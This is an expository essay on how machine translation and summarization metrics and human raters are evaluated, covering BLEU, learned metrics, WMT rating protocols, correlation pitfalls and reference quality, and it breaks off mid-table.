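# What the history of machine translation metrics predicts about human raters

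## How translation quality is measured

Machine translation software translates text from one human language into another. To find out whether a change has made a system better, developers can ask bilingual people to rate the output, or they can run a metric, a program that scores output automatically. People are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use metrics in their daily work. To decide which metrics to trust, researchers apply both methods to the same translations and see how closely the automatic scores follow the human ones. They call this meta-evaluation.

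Most of the evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Its organisers collect new source texts, gather translations of them from research groups, companies and online services, and have human raters judge the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of 60 systems. Since 2007 a companion task has tested metrics on the same outputs, so there are nearly two decades of results on how well metrics agreed with people as the systems improved. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) notes that BLEU, the most widely used metric, agreed poorly with human scores in most years from 2006 to 2012, and that most metrics agreed closely with them on the neural-network systems of the late 2010s. Metrics usually score good systems above bad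 ones, but their agreement with people becomes unstable when only a few systems of similar quality are compared, which is the comparison developers most often need.

Researchers check metrics against human ratings, and they check human ratings mostly against other human ratings. This was tolerable while any competent bilingual could see what was wrong with a machine translation. It is less tolerable now that people also rate chatbot answers and summaries from systems whose mistakes they may not be able to find. If whatever makes metrics unreliable also affects human raters, researchers have no higher standard in routine use that would reveal it.

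### BLEU

For most of WMT's history the default metric was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published in 2002. BLEU counts the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that a system's output shares with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. For each length from one to four words, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram is counted as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" ten times raises a system's score very little.

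Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could print only the few words it was likely to get right. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output's length c and the reference's length r:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Suppose the reference translation is "The committee will not approve the new budget this week". One system produces "The committee will now approve the new budget this week", which differs by one letter but reverses the meaning. Another produces "This week the panel will not pass the new budget", which is a good translation. All three sentences have ten words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and only the matches affect the score.

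| Sequence length | "…will now approve…" (wrong) | "This week the panel…" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| 3 words | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 4 words | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

The good paraphrase scores zero because the formula multiplies the precisions and one of them is zero. Programs that score single sentences usually soften this by smoothing, for example by adding one to the matches and totals for the longer sequences. With that change, the wrong sentence still scores higher than the good paraphrase, 0.70 to 0.32. If a system stopped after "The committee will not", every word sequence in its output would match the reference, but the brevity penalty would cut its score to e^(−1.5), or 0.22.

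BLEU's inventors designed it for whole test sets, not single sentences. It pools its counts over the set, often one or two thousand sentences, so unlucky wordings partly cancel out. They also designed it for several references per sentence, which would have given the paraphrase more to match, but Mathur and colleagues point out that in recent years researchers have used only one. A similar metric, chrF, counts sequences of characters instead of words, so "approved" earns partial credit against "approve". WMT (2026) still listed both metrics among the baselines for its latest evaluation task.

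### Metrics trained on human ratings

A learned metric predicts the score a human rater would give. COMET-22, a widely used one, starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on text in many languages. The network converts the source, the output and the reference into vectors (lists of numbers that capture something of each text's meaning), and a further layer converts the vectors into one score. Its developers trained it on translations that people had rated, adjusting its weights until its scores came close to the human ones. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that the training data were WMT's human ratings from 2017 to 2019 plus one other collection. Unlike BLEU, a learned metric can treat "panel" and "committee" as near equivalents.

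Some metrics need only the source and the output, with no reference. Researchers call this quality estimation. COMETKiwi is the reference-free counterpart of COMET-22. *PEAR* (2026), trained on differences between human ratings, takes a source and two candidate translations and predicts which is better and by how much. The newest approach is to prompt a large language model to grade the translation, without special training.

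Researchers use human ratings both to train learned metrics and to evaluate them. If raters consistently overlook some kind of error, a metric trained on their scores will miss it too, and a meta-evaluation against similar raters will count the shared omission as agreement.

### What raters see and do

WMT has changed its instructions to raters several times. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the history. In 2006 and 2007 raters gave separate scores for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency (how well the text reads). In 2008 the organisers switched to relative ranking, in which a rater orders several outputs for the same source. Ranking took less effort, and raters agreed with each other more. But a ranking doesn't show how good each translation is or how far apart they are, so the best of five terrible translations gets the same first place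 as the best of five excellent ones.

Direct assessment (DA) replaced ranking in 2017. The rater sees one translation beside either the reference or the source, and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the translation conveys the meaning. Since some raters are harsher than others, the organisers standardise each person's scores before averaging them for each system. A single DA score is unreliable. To compare translations of individual sentences, *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) kept only pairs whose scores were more than 25 points apart and discarded the rest as possible ties. System averages are more reliable because each is based on many ratings, typically 1,500 to 2,500 in 2019. Raters who compare output with a reference will mark down a correct translation wherever the reference is wrong, so their scores share a weakness with metrics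 that use references.

The metrics task moved to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in 2021, after a study found that crowd workers' ratings disagreed with those of professionals. An MQM rater is a trained specialist who marks each error in the text, assigns it a category such as terminology or style, and grades it as minor or major. The rater gives no overall score. A formula computes one:

MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

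MQM is slow, and by Kocmi and colleagues' estimate a segment (the sentence or paragraph that a rater scores as one unit) can cost up to ten times as much as under DA. In their compromise protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater marks minor and major errors without categorising them, then sets a 0–100 slider with the marked errors in view. The tutorial uses the German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" ("The dog ran outside"). Raters learn to give 80 to "The dog walked outside", which has one minor error, and 20 to "The dog stayed inside", which has a major error. "The walked outside" also has a major error, because the dog is missing, and gets 5. MQM's weights would give these −1, −5 and −5, so MQM would score the last two the same. MQM also adds up the penalties, so a text twice as long with the same density of errors scores twice as badly.

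By 2025 WMT was using ESA for 14 of its 16 human-rated language pairs and MQM for the other two. In 2026 it adopted contrastive ESA, which puts several translations of the same source on one screen. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues developed this method in *Contrastive ESA* (2026).

Raters can differ greatly in how strict they are and still agree about which system is better, at least when the systems differ enough. As part of the ESA study, Kocmi and colleagues hired experienced MQM raters to repeat work that WMT's own MQM raters had done on English–German translations. WMT's raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new group marked 0.53. Even so, the systems' average scores put 74 of the 78 possible pairs in the same order in both campaigns.

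Individual judgments are much less reliable. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. The ten scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. When the team turned the scores into preferences between pairs of translations, the average annotator matched the "gold" preference 54.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The gold standard was itself an average of the ten annotators' scores, after experts had revised them.

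One routine check of raters has a known right answer. Organisers can plant an error, for instance by overwriting part of a translation with random words, and see whether raters mark it down. In the ESA study, raters scored the intact version higher in 86% of cases under ESA and 78% under MQM. The check catches inattentive raters, but it is weak evidence of whether an attentive rater would notice a subtle mistranslation.

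### How researchers compare a metric with people

Agreement can be measured at two levels. At segment level, researchers ask whether the metric's scores for individual passages follow the human scores for those passages. At system level, they first average over the whole test set, so that each system has one human score and one metric score, and then compare the two lists. The usual statistic has been Pearson's correlation r, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when the line falls. Suppose four systems get these averages:

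| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 38 |
| B | 78 | 40 |
| C | 76 | 42 |
| D | 50 | 20 |

Here r is 0.96, even though the metric ranks the three good systems in exactly the reverse order. The correlation is high almost entirely because of D, which is so bad that any metric could detect it. Without D, r is −1. Similarly, in 2019, correlations for several language pairs dropped towards zero or below when WMT's organisers looked only at the top systems.

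Pairwise accuracy is harder to fool in this way. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, argued that developers use metrics mainly to choose between two systems, so the test should be how often the metric picks the same winner as people:

Pairwise accuracy = (pairs that metric and humans put in the same order) / (all pairs)

Four systems make six pairs. The metric in the example ranks the three pairs involving D correctly and the other three incorrectly, for an accuracy of 50%. The same calculation works for individual passages, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) uses it at both levels, leaving out pairs with tied human scores. Pairwise accuracy is a rescaled version of an older statistic, Kendall's rank correlation τ, which equals twice the accuracy minus one and is therefore zero here.

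On 3,344 pairs of real systems, Kocmi and colleagues found that BLEU was 74.6% accurate and COMET, an earlier model in the same family as COMET-22, was 83.4% accurate. When they kept only the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings differed by a statistically significant amount, the figures rose to 88.2% and 96.5%. Much of the apparent unreliability of metrics therefore comes from pairs where the human judgment is uncertain.

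Pairwise accuracy ignores this uncertainty and counts a win that could easily be due to chance the same as a decisive one. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposed a soft version, which WMT adopted the same year. For each pair of systems, it computes one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. A p-value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, near 1 means strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means no evidence either way. The metric's score for the pair is 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.45, both favor the first system, so ordinary pairwise accuracy gives the metric full credit, while the soft version gives it 0.57.

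Large language models now lead by that measure. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official WMT results for 2026, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 at system level without a reference translation. COMET-22 scored 0.862 and COMETKiwi 0.724. chrF, which counts characters, scored 0.890, higher than both of those learned metrics.

These statistics count every disagreement between raters and a metric as the metric's error, so they cannot detect a rater's mistake. When Kocmi and colleagues narrowed their data to the 1,176 pairs with the clearest human verdicts, even COMET agreed with the raters on only 99.2% of them. They left open whether the metrics or the raters were wrong about the rest.

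### Ceiling, lost resolution and lost validity

When a measure can no longer distinguish between good systems, people tend to call it saturated. They use the word for three different problems, each of which needs a different fix.

A **ceiling** means that nearly all outputs get scores near the top of the scale. Suppose raters score two systems on 100 weather reports, giving 100 points to 97 of one system's translations and 98 of the other's, and 90 points to the rest. The averages are 99.7 and 99.8. One system may be far better at contracts or poetry, but the weather reports are too easy to reveal the difference. Harder texts can help, and in 2025 WMT's organisers began using a program to pick source documents likely to be difficult. The rating protocol also affects how many translations get top marks. In the English–German data that the ESA study used, MQM raters found no errors in 30.8%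 of cases, while only 5.2% of DA scores were 100.

**Lost resolution** means that a measure is still right on average but too noisy to separate the systems being compared. Suppose one system's true score is one point higher than another's on a 100-point scale, and individual ratings scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 15, roughly the spread among Tencent's annotators. With 200 independent ratings per system, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/200), or 1.5 points, and the better system scores higher in only about 75% of evaluations. Paying for more ratings can solve this problem. With 1,800 per system, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the better system scores higher about 98% of the time.

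**Lost validity** is worse, because the measure favours the worse system however many ratings anyone collects. For example, one system might be accurate but slightly stiff, while another reads beautifully but misstates a fact in every tenth passage. Careful experts would give them 80 and 74. If the hired raters don't notice the false facts, their scores might centre on 78 and 80. With the same scatter as before, 200 ratings per system would put the worse system first about 91% of the time, and 1,800 would do so practically always, so paying for more ratings would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

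When human raters share a mistake, they can still agree with each other and produce narrow error bars, so the results of their evaluation won't reveal it. Errors in automatic metrics are easier to find because the metrics have always been checked against a better judge, human raters. In 2025, the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower, and the organisers concluded that the automatic scores were biased. The only comparable check on the raters themselves is a more careful or more expert human, for as long as one can be found.

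## Why correlations fall when systems are close in quality

In 2019 WMT's organisers, Ma and colleagues, found that metrics seemed to stop working on the best translation systems. Over all 22 English–German systems, BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.969 with the human scores. They then recalculated the correlation on smaller and smaller groups, each time leaving out the systems that raters had scored lowest. The correlation was below 0.5 over the top ten systems and negative over the top six and the top four, which means that BLEU tended to give the better systems in those two groups lower scores.

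They saw a clear downward trend in 7 of that year's 18 language pairs, for most of the newer metrics as well as for BLEU. If the human evaluation was sound, they wrote, BLEU was "no longer a reliable metric for judging our best systems". On that reading, the systems had become too good for the metric and might later become too good for human raters. But WMT's top systems were also closer to each other in quality than the whole field was, and closeness alone lowers a correlation at any level of quality. If closeness is the cause, the prediction for human raters is milder. They will struggle to tell apart any two similar systems, good or bad, but more ratings will often help.

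### How one bad system inflates a correlation

The 0.969 correlation came largely from one system, en_de_task, which was far worse than the other 21. Among most of the others, the correlation was about 0.5. Mathur and colleagues tested how much en_de_task mattered by drawing random sets of ten systems from the 22. Whenever a set included it, every metric they looked at correlated above 0.97 with the human scores.

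They then removed outliers from all the language pairs by a fixed rule. The obvious rule would use the mean and standard deviation of the systems' scores, but a very bad system drags the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so it can hide. Medians are more robust. The rule starts from the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = 1.483 × median of |system's score − median score|

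Mathur and colleagues counted a system as an outlier if its human score was more than 2.5 median absolute deviations from the median. They used only human scores for this test because a system that raters score high and a metric scores low may reveal a real error by the metric, which has to stay in the data.

| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
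| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian–English | BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

On English–German, BLEU correlated with human scores about as well as ESIM, a learned metric, when the outliers were included, but clearly worse when they were removed. The correlation for a second program that computes BLEU fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.42. YiSi-2, which compares the output directly with the source, had correctly given the system en_de_task a low score, but its scores for the remaining systems were unrelated to the human scores. Removing an outlier can also raise correlations, as it did for Gujarati–English, where most metrics had overrated one bad system.

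### Testing whether quality matters

Ma and colleagues removed the weakest systems one by one, which raised the average quality of the group but also reduced the number of systems. Mathur and colleagues kept the number fixed. They sorted the systems by human score and calculated the correlation over the worst four, then moved up one system at a time until they reached the best four. They did the same with groups of eight. If metrics fail on strong systems, the correlation should drop towards the top consistently across language pairs.

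The correlation between metric scores and human ratings varied erratically across small groups of systems. For German–English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 with the human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 on those ranked first to fourth. The two groups have three systems in common, so changing one system was enough to reverse the correlation. ESIM's correlation changed in the opposite direction. Groups of eight gave steadier results, but still showed no consistent trend with quality.

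The language pairs with the best translations don't support the 2019 explanation either. In four of them, the top systems came close to human translators. As the comparison narrowed to the top systems, the correlation fell for German–English and English–German, stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that WMT's typical 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve, so the 2019 explanation is neither proven nor refuted.

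### What error alone predicts

A simple model shows how large an effect to expect from closeness. Each system has a true quality q, and its two scores each equal q plus some error:

metric score = q + metric error

human score = q + human error

Assume that the two errors have nothing to do with each other or with q. Let Vq be the variance of true quality across the systems (the square of its standard deviation), and let Vm and Vh be the variances of the metric's and the raters' errors. The scores rise and fall together only because both contain q, so their covariance is Vq. The variance of each score is Vq plus the variance of its own error. Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

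r = Vq / √((Vq + Vm)(Vq + Vh))

In the table, the errors stay fixed, with Vm = 1 and Vh = 0.25, while the systems become more alike. The last column gives the probability that four systems show a negative correlation by chance, assuming quality and errors are normally distributed.

| Vq | Standard deviation of true quality | r | Chance of a negative r with four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 points | 0.96 | under 1% |
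| 1 | 1 point | 0.63 | 13% |
| 0.25 | half a point | 0.32 | 30% |

The metric's errors are the same size in the bottom row as in the top one, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. The formula doesn't include the systems' average quality, so a group of similar, terrible systems would give the same low correlation as a group of similar, excellent ones. Mathur and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Correlations were high wherever a group included a very bad system, and unstable in small groups of similar systems.

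### When a negative correlation means bias

The formula never gives a negative number, however small Vq becomes. Independent errors can produce a negative correlation in a small group, but with the numbers in the bottom row, the chance of this falls from 30% with four systems to 17% with ten and less than 0.1% with a hundred. WMT picked its top systems by their noisy human scores, but this makes no difference if everything is normally distributed, because metric scores still rise with human scores, on average, within any slice of the ranking.

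A negative correlation that lasts must therefore come from errors that aren't independent. Without that assumption, the covariance has three more terms:

covariance = Vq + cov(q, metric error) + cov(q, human error) + cov(metric error, human error)

The total is negative only if the last three terms add up to a negative number larger in size than Vq. This could happen if the best systems improve mainly by translating more freely and are scored by a metric that counts matching words. If each extra point of quality raises the score by one point but the freer wording lowers it by 1.5, the score falls by half a point for every point of quality gained. A larger test set would only make this fall clearer, so the metric has lost validity. Poor reference translations can cause this kind of bias.

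The algebra is the same for metrics and raters, so raters who consistently marked down the better systems would produce the same lasting negative correlation. The last term can also be positive. In 2019, WMT's raters judged translations into English against the same reference the metrics used, so raters and metrics could agree more closely than their accuracy justified.

WMT's negative values are weak evidence of bias. The results for the top four and top six English–German systems are not independent, because the four are among the six and both results depend on the same human scores. Negative values from several metrics add little evidence, because metrics tend to make the same mistakes. When Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems, more than half of each metric's wrong decisions were errors that all five made.

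### The same dispute over summaries

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries had a similar argument. Their standard metric is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) pointed out that researchers were still testing metrics on human ratings from 2008 and 2009, when most systems were mediocre by later standards. To see how metrics behave on better summaries, Peyrard generated 160,523 summaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the most successful ones. Many of these summaries scored very high on one of five metrics.

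Nobody had rated the high-scoring summaries, so Peyrard compared the metrics with each other. ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest word sequence two texts share. The two metrics ranked the old summaries fairly similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.53, but on the high-scoring summaries τ was −0.19. The τ between ROUGE-2 and a variant that gives credit for words of similar meaning fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

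Part of this fall comes from how Peyrard chose the high-scoring group. A summary qualified if it scored above a standard baseline program on at least one metric, so one with a low ROUGE-2 score had to score high on another. This rule makes even unrelated metrics look negatively correlated, because it removes the summaries that score low on all of them.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found a second problem, which was that Peyrard had compared a wide range of scores with a narrower one. Bhandari's team divided the range into three equal parts and examined each separately. Over the whole range, the τ between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's vectors, was 0.66. It was 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. Metrics disagreed about summaries of similar quality whether the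 summaries were good or bad, as the error model predicts.

Bhandari and colleagues also checked a ratio that Peyrard had used as further evidence. For any given summary, we can find all the summaries that at least one metric scores higher. The ratio is the share of these that every metric scores higher. It falls as the given summary gets better, which Peyrard took as a sign of growing disagreement between metrics. But it fell in the same way when Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metrics' scores with random numbers.

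### The differences that researchers publish

Neither of these experiments could show which metric was right, because neither compared the metrics with human ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) made that comparison in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, using two sets of human ratings, of 16 and 25 systems. They surveyed recent papers and found that researchers typically reported an improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts single words. They then tested how well ROUGE-1 agreed with raters on systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than that.

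ROUGE-1 hardly agreed with the raters on the fifth of system pairs that were closest in quality. Kendall's τ on these pairs was 0.08 in the first dataset and 0 in the second, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. ROUGE-1 therefore picked the raters' preferred system about 54% and 50% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. BERTScore did better. In the first dataset, its τ fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

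These estimates are rough. The closest fifth of the pairs in the first dataset contains only 24 pairs, and the human scores came from 100 summaries per system. Deutsch and colleagues estimate that two human rankings from different sets of 100 documents would agree with a τ of at most about 0.85. Any metric will also do badly on pairs that it scores almost equally, because a tiny error can reverse their order. But the score differences on which ROUGE did badly were the same size as the improvements that researchers were using it to claim.

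Most machine translation papers reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, and Mathur and colleagues found that raters confirmed a gain of that size about half the time. Even when systems were 3 to 5 BLEU points apart, human ratings showed no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Many small gains can still add up to a real one. In summarization, Deutsch and colleagues expected that steady improvement in ROUGE over several years does reflect better summaries, even if many of the individual steps don't.

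### AI judges that give everything a nine

Developers now often ask a language model to grade each summary, but the grades have clustered near the top of the scale. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, had an AI judge score five models' summaries of scientific papers, government reports and patents. The models' average scores were all between 9.00 and 9.55 out of 10. On a separate hallucination score, which drops when a summary contains invented content, every average was at least 9.97.

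A narrow range of scores can still be useful. The scientific papers alone numbered 6,440, and with that many documents even a gap of a tenth of a point may be well beyond chance. The usefulness of the scores depends on how much of the remaining spread reflects quality rather than the judge's errors. Fahimi and colleagues couldn't determine this because they had no human preferences to compare the scores with, and the models may have been almost equally good.

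For the same reason, a wider spread isn't always an improvement. When Fahimi and colleagues gave the models several documents at once and a limit of 100 words, the hallucination scores fell by about 5 points on average. They attribute the drop to the judge counting details left out to save space as false claims, not to the models inventing more. They propose other scores that measure how many of a document's main points the summary keeps, and these separate the models more widely. They leave testing whether people prefer the higher-scoring models to future work.

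### Where people do worse than metrics

The error model applies to both people and metrics, but their errors change differently with more data. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured this on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT's 2016 to 2019 evaluations. They repeatedly resampled the ratings and test sentences to see which disagreements between BLEU and the raters were due to chance. BLEU disagreed with the human verdict in 14.1% of cases. They attributed 12.7 percentage points of this to bias, meaning pairs on which BLEU would favour the wrong system even with an unlimited test set, and the rest to chance in the ratings and the choice of sentences.

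A metric's error is mostly a fixed bias for or against each system. This bias is too small to matter when two systems are far apart in quality, but it can reverse their order when they are close, and a larger test set won't correct that. The metric is then no longer valid for comparing that pair. Over many pairs, the biases favor the better system about as often as the worse one, so the overall correlation can still be positive.

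Human error mostly shrinks as ratings accumulate, but before there are enough of them it can be larger than the metric's error. Wei and Jia found that some metrics identify the better system more often than people do when there are few human ratings or when the systems are very close in quality. In a similar case at WMT in 2020, the first human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better. When the organisers had the translations rated again, the result favoured the metrics.

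Wei and Jia define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human ratings, which makes human raters unbiased by definition. Raters can then be noisy but not wrong as a group, so the definition rules out any loss of validity in human ratings.

Human scores can also depend on which other systems are in the evaluation. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) showed that standardisation, WMT's correction for harsh and lenient raters, can cause this, because it treats a rater who happened to get bad translations the same as a harsh one. If a rater gives four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75 points, each 50 becomes 0, the average, after standardisation. The same 50 becomes +0.39 if the four scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100.

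This matters little if every rater sees a similar mix of systems. But from 2019, WMT gave many raters whole documents, each translated by one system, so the mix varied between raters. In simulations with real WMT data, Knowles found that very good or very bad systems could change the ranking of the others. So an outlier can shift the human scores that researchers use to check a metric, as well as make the metric look better than it is.

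### How many votes a close comparison needs

Chatbot evaluations often use a simpler method than scoring, in which a person sees two answers and votes for the better one. If people prefer one system with probability 0.5 + d, the number of votes needed to detect that preference depends almost entirely on d.

With n independent votes between two equally good systems, the share of votes for either has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The usual test declares a winner when the share is at least 1.96 standard errors away from one half. To pass that test 80% of the time, the better system's true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. Setting d = 2.80 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives:

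n ≈ 1.96 / d²

If people prefer the better system 60% of the time, 196 votes are enough to detect the difference. If they prefer it 52% of the time, it takes 4,900. Halving the margin above 50% quadruples the number of votes needed.

A 52% preference is about what the one-point gap in the earlier example of lost resolution would produce.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compared these requirements with real votes, using a stricter standard of 90% instead of 80%, which raises the formula to 2.63/d². Much of the data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and choose the better answer. Most of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes, not counting ties, were easy to tell apart. In the median pair, people preferred the better model 82% of the time, so 26 votes would have been enough.

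Six of the 34 pairs had a margin of 10 percentage points or less. The median among these was about 57%, which requires 506 votes. The share of close pairs was similar for image generators, at 14%, and much higher for programming assistants, at 41%. Lee notes that pairs with clear contrasts tend to attract more votes on Chatbot Arena, so the pairs with at least 200 votes may be easier than average.

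Lee proved that concentrating on the most informative kinds of question saves no substantial number of votes when the difference between two systems is spread evenly over all kinds, which was the usual case in the data. It can help when the difference is confined to a few kinds, for instance if two chatbots are equally good at everything except mathematics. A separate remedy is to choose the questions more carefully from the start and include harder ones. Results varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Chatbot Arena, but 3 of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were still close. Their median margin was under 4 points, which would take almost 1,900 votes to detect.

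All of these numbers hold only if the votes are independent. If the votes are slightly correlated, for example because many voters share the same taste, each new vote adds less information than the one before. With a correlation of ρ between any two votes, n votes carry only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which never exceeds 1/ρ however large n becomes.

Lee calculated that detecting a 55% preference takes 1,051 independent votes. If the correlation between votes is 0.0001, the number rises to 1,174. At 0.001, no number is enough, because even millions of votes provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. Lee looked for correlation among votes on the same question in Chatbot Arena and found practically none. That check can't detect an error that voters share across all questions, because such an error shifts the win rate itself.

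## When the reference text is worse than the machine output

A reference-based metric measures how close an output is to one human translation. This works as long as closer outputs are also better. Weak systems make many errors that the human translator avoided, so fixing those errors brings their output closer to the reference. Once few errors are left, a system can improve while its output moves further from the reference.

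Some differences between an output and the reference are errors in the output. Others are errors in the reference that the output avoids, and the rest are harmless rewordings. A metric that counts matching words deducts points for all of them.

| System | Its own errors | Reference errors it avoids | Harmless rewordings | Total differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 1 | 15 | 56 |
| Middling | 20 | 2 | 15 | 37 |
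| Strong and literal | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Strong and free | 1 | 4 | 25 | 30 |

The middling system makes half as many errors as the weak one, and the metric correctly gives it a higher score. The free system is better than the literal one because it makes fewer errors and repeats fewer of the reference's errors. But it differs from the reference in 30 places, while the literal system differs in 17, so the metric ranks it lower. A larger test set would give the same result, so the metric is no longer valid for comparing these two systems.

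Poor references distort the ranking when one system resembles them more than another does for reasons unrelated to quality. If the two strong systems had reworded equally often, the metric would have given them the same score despite the poor references.

### Rule-based systems and BLEU

Researchers noticed the problem long before machines could compete with human translators. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared Systran, a commercial system that relied on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. The statistical systems had learned from translated proceedings of the European Parliament, which were also the source of the test texts. Systran's BLEU score was much lower than its human ratings for fluency and adequacy would suggest, because the statistical systems, unlike Systran, had picked up the phrases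 that parliamentary translators habitually use.

They found a second case in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation by NIST, the US standards agency. Human raters ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing between alternative machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result, which made it better without making it more like the references.

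BLEU's record at WMT fits this explanation. It was poor while rule-based and statistical systems still competed, and improved once nearly all systems learned from similar data. WMT also changed how raters scored translations during this time, which may account for part of the improvement.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. It concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU as a diagnostic tool when developing translation systems, but not to test scientific hypotheses, judge individual texts or evaluate tasks other than translation. Two good translations of a sentence must at least express the same content, but two good answers to an open question may share hardly any words.

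### References that read like translations

Even a reference without errors can favour the wrong system. Human translators tend to stay close to the structure of the source. For example, they may keep the order of an English sentence in German where a German writer would have rearranged it. Researchers call this style translationese. A system that translates literally will match such a reference more often than one that writes natural German.

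For *BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to reword the references from WMT's 2019 English–German evaluation as much as possible without changing the meaning, then scored the systems again. All BLEU scores dropped sharply because fewer words matched. But the ranking of the systems moved closer to the human ranking. The other metrics they tried also correlated better with human scores, including ones that compare meaning using a neural network's vectors.

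Raters had judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references. The paraphrases were still better for evaluating systems, because a system could no longer raise its score by reproducing the translators' most predictable wording. Adding more ordinary references didn't have the same benefit. BLEU counts matches with any of them, so if they all contain translationese, literal output still has the advantage.

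In a second paper, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag, Foster and colleagues built two English–German systems, choosing the design of one by its BLEU score on standard references and the design of the other by its score on paraphrased references. The second system scored about 5 BLEU points lower on the standard references, so developers who relied on the usual test would have discarded it, but raters judged it significantly better.

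### When human translators rank below machines

Two years later, WMT's metrics organisers gave up on BLEU in a results paper subtitled *Stop Using BLEU* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022). Professional raters had marked errors in translations from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English, and metrics that count matching words agreed poorly with their judgments. Learned metrics did much better, and did so across news, social media, online shopping and customer chats. A learned metric can score a harmless rewording correctly, which removes most of one column in the table above, but it can't always identify whether the output or the reference is wrong when the two differ on a fact.

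That weakness mattered in 2023, when some of the references were bad. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) re-examined WMT's error annotations, for which raters had marked errors in the human reference as well as the machine translations, without assuming the reference was correct. The Chinese–English reference ranked 12th out of 16. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), who ran that year's metrics task, concluded that bad references had distorted the results for some language pairs. As a possible remedy, they built synthetic references from the machine translations that raters had scored highest. These can show how much damage a bad reference does, but building them requires the human ratings that a metric is supposed to replace.

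The human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024.

| Year and language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
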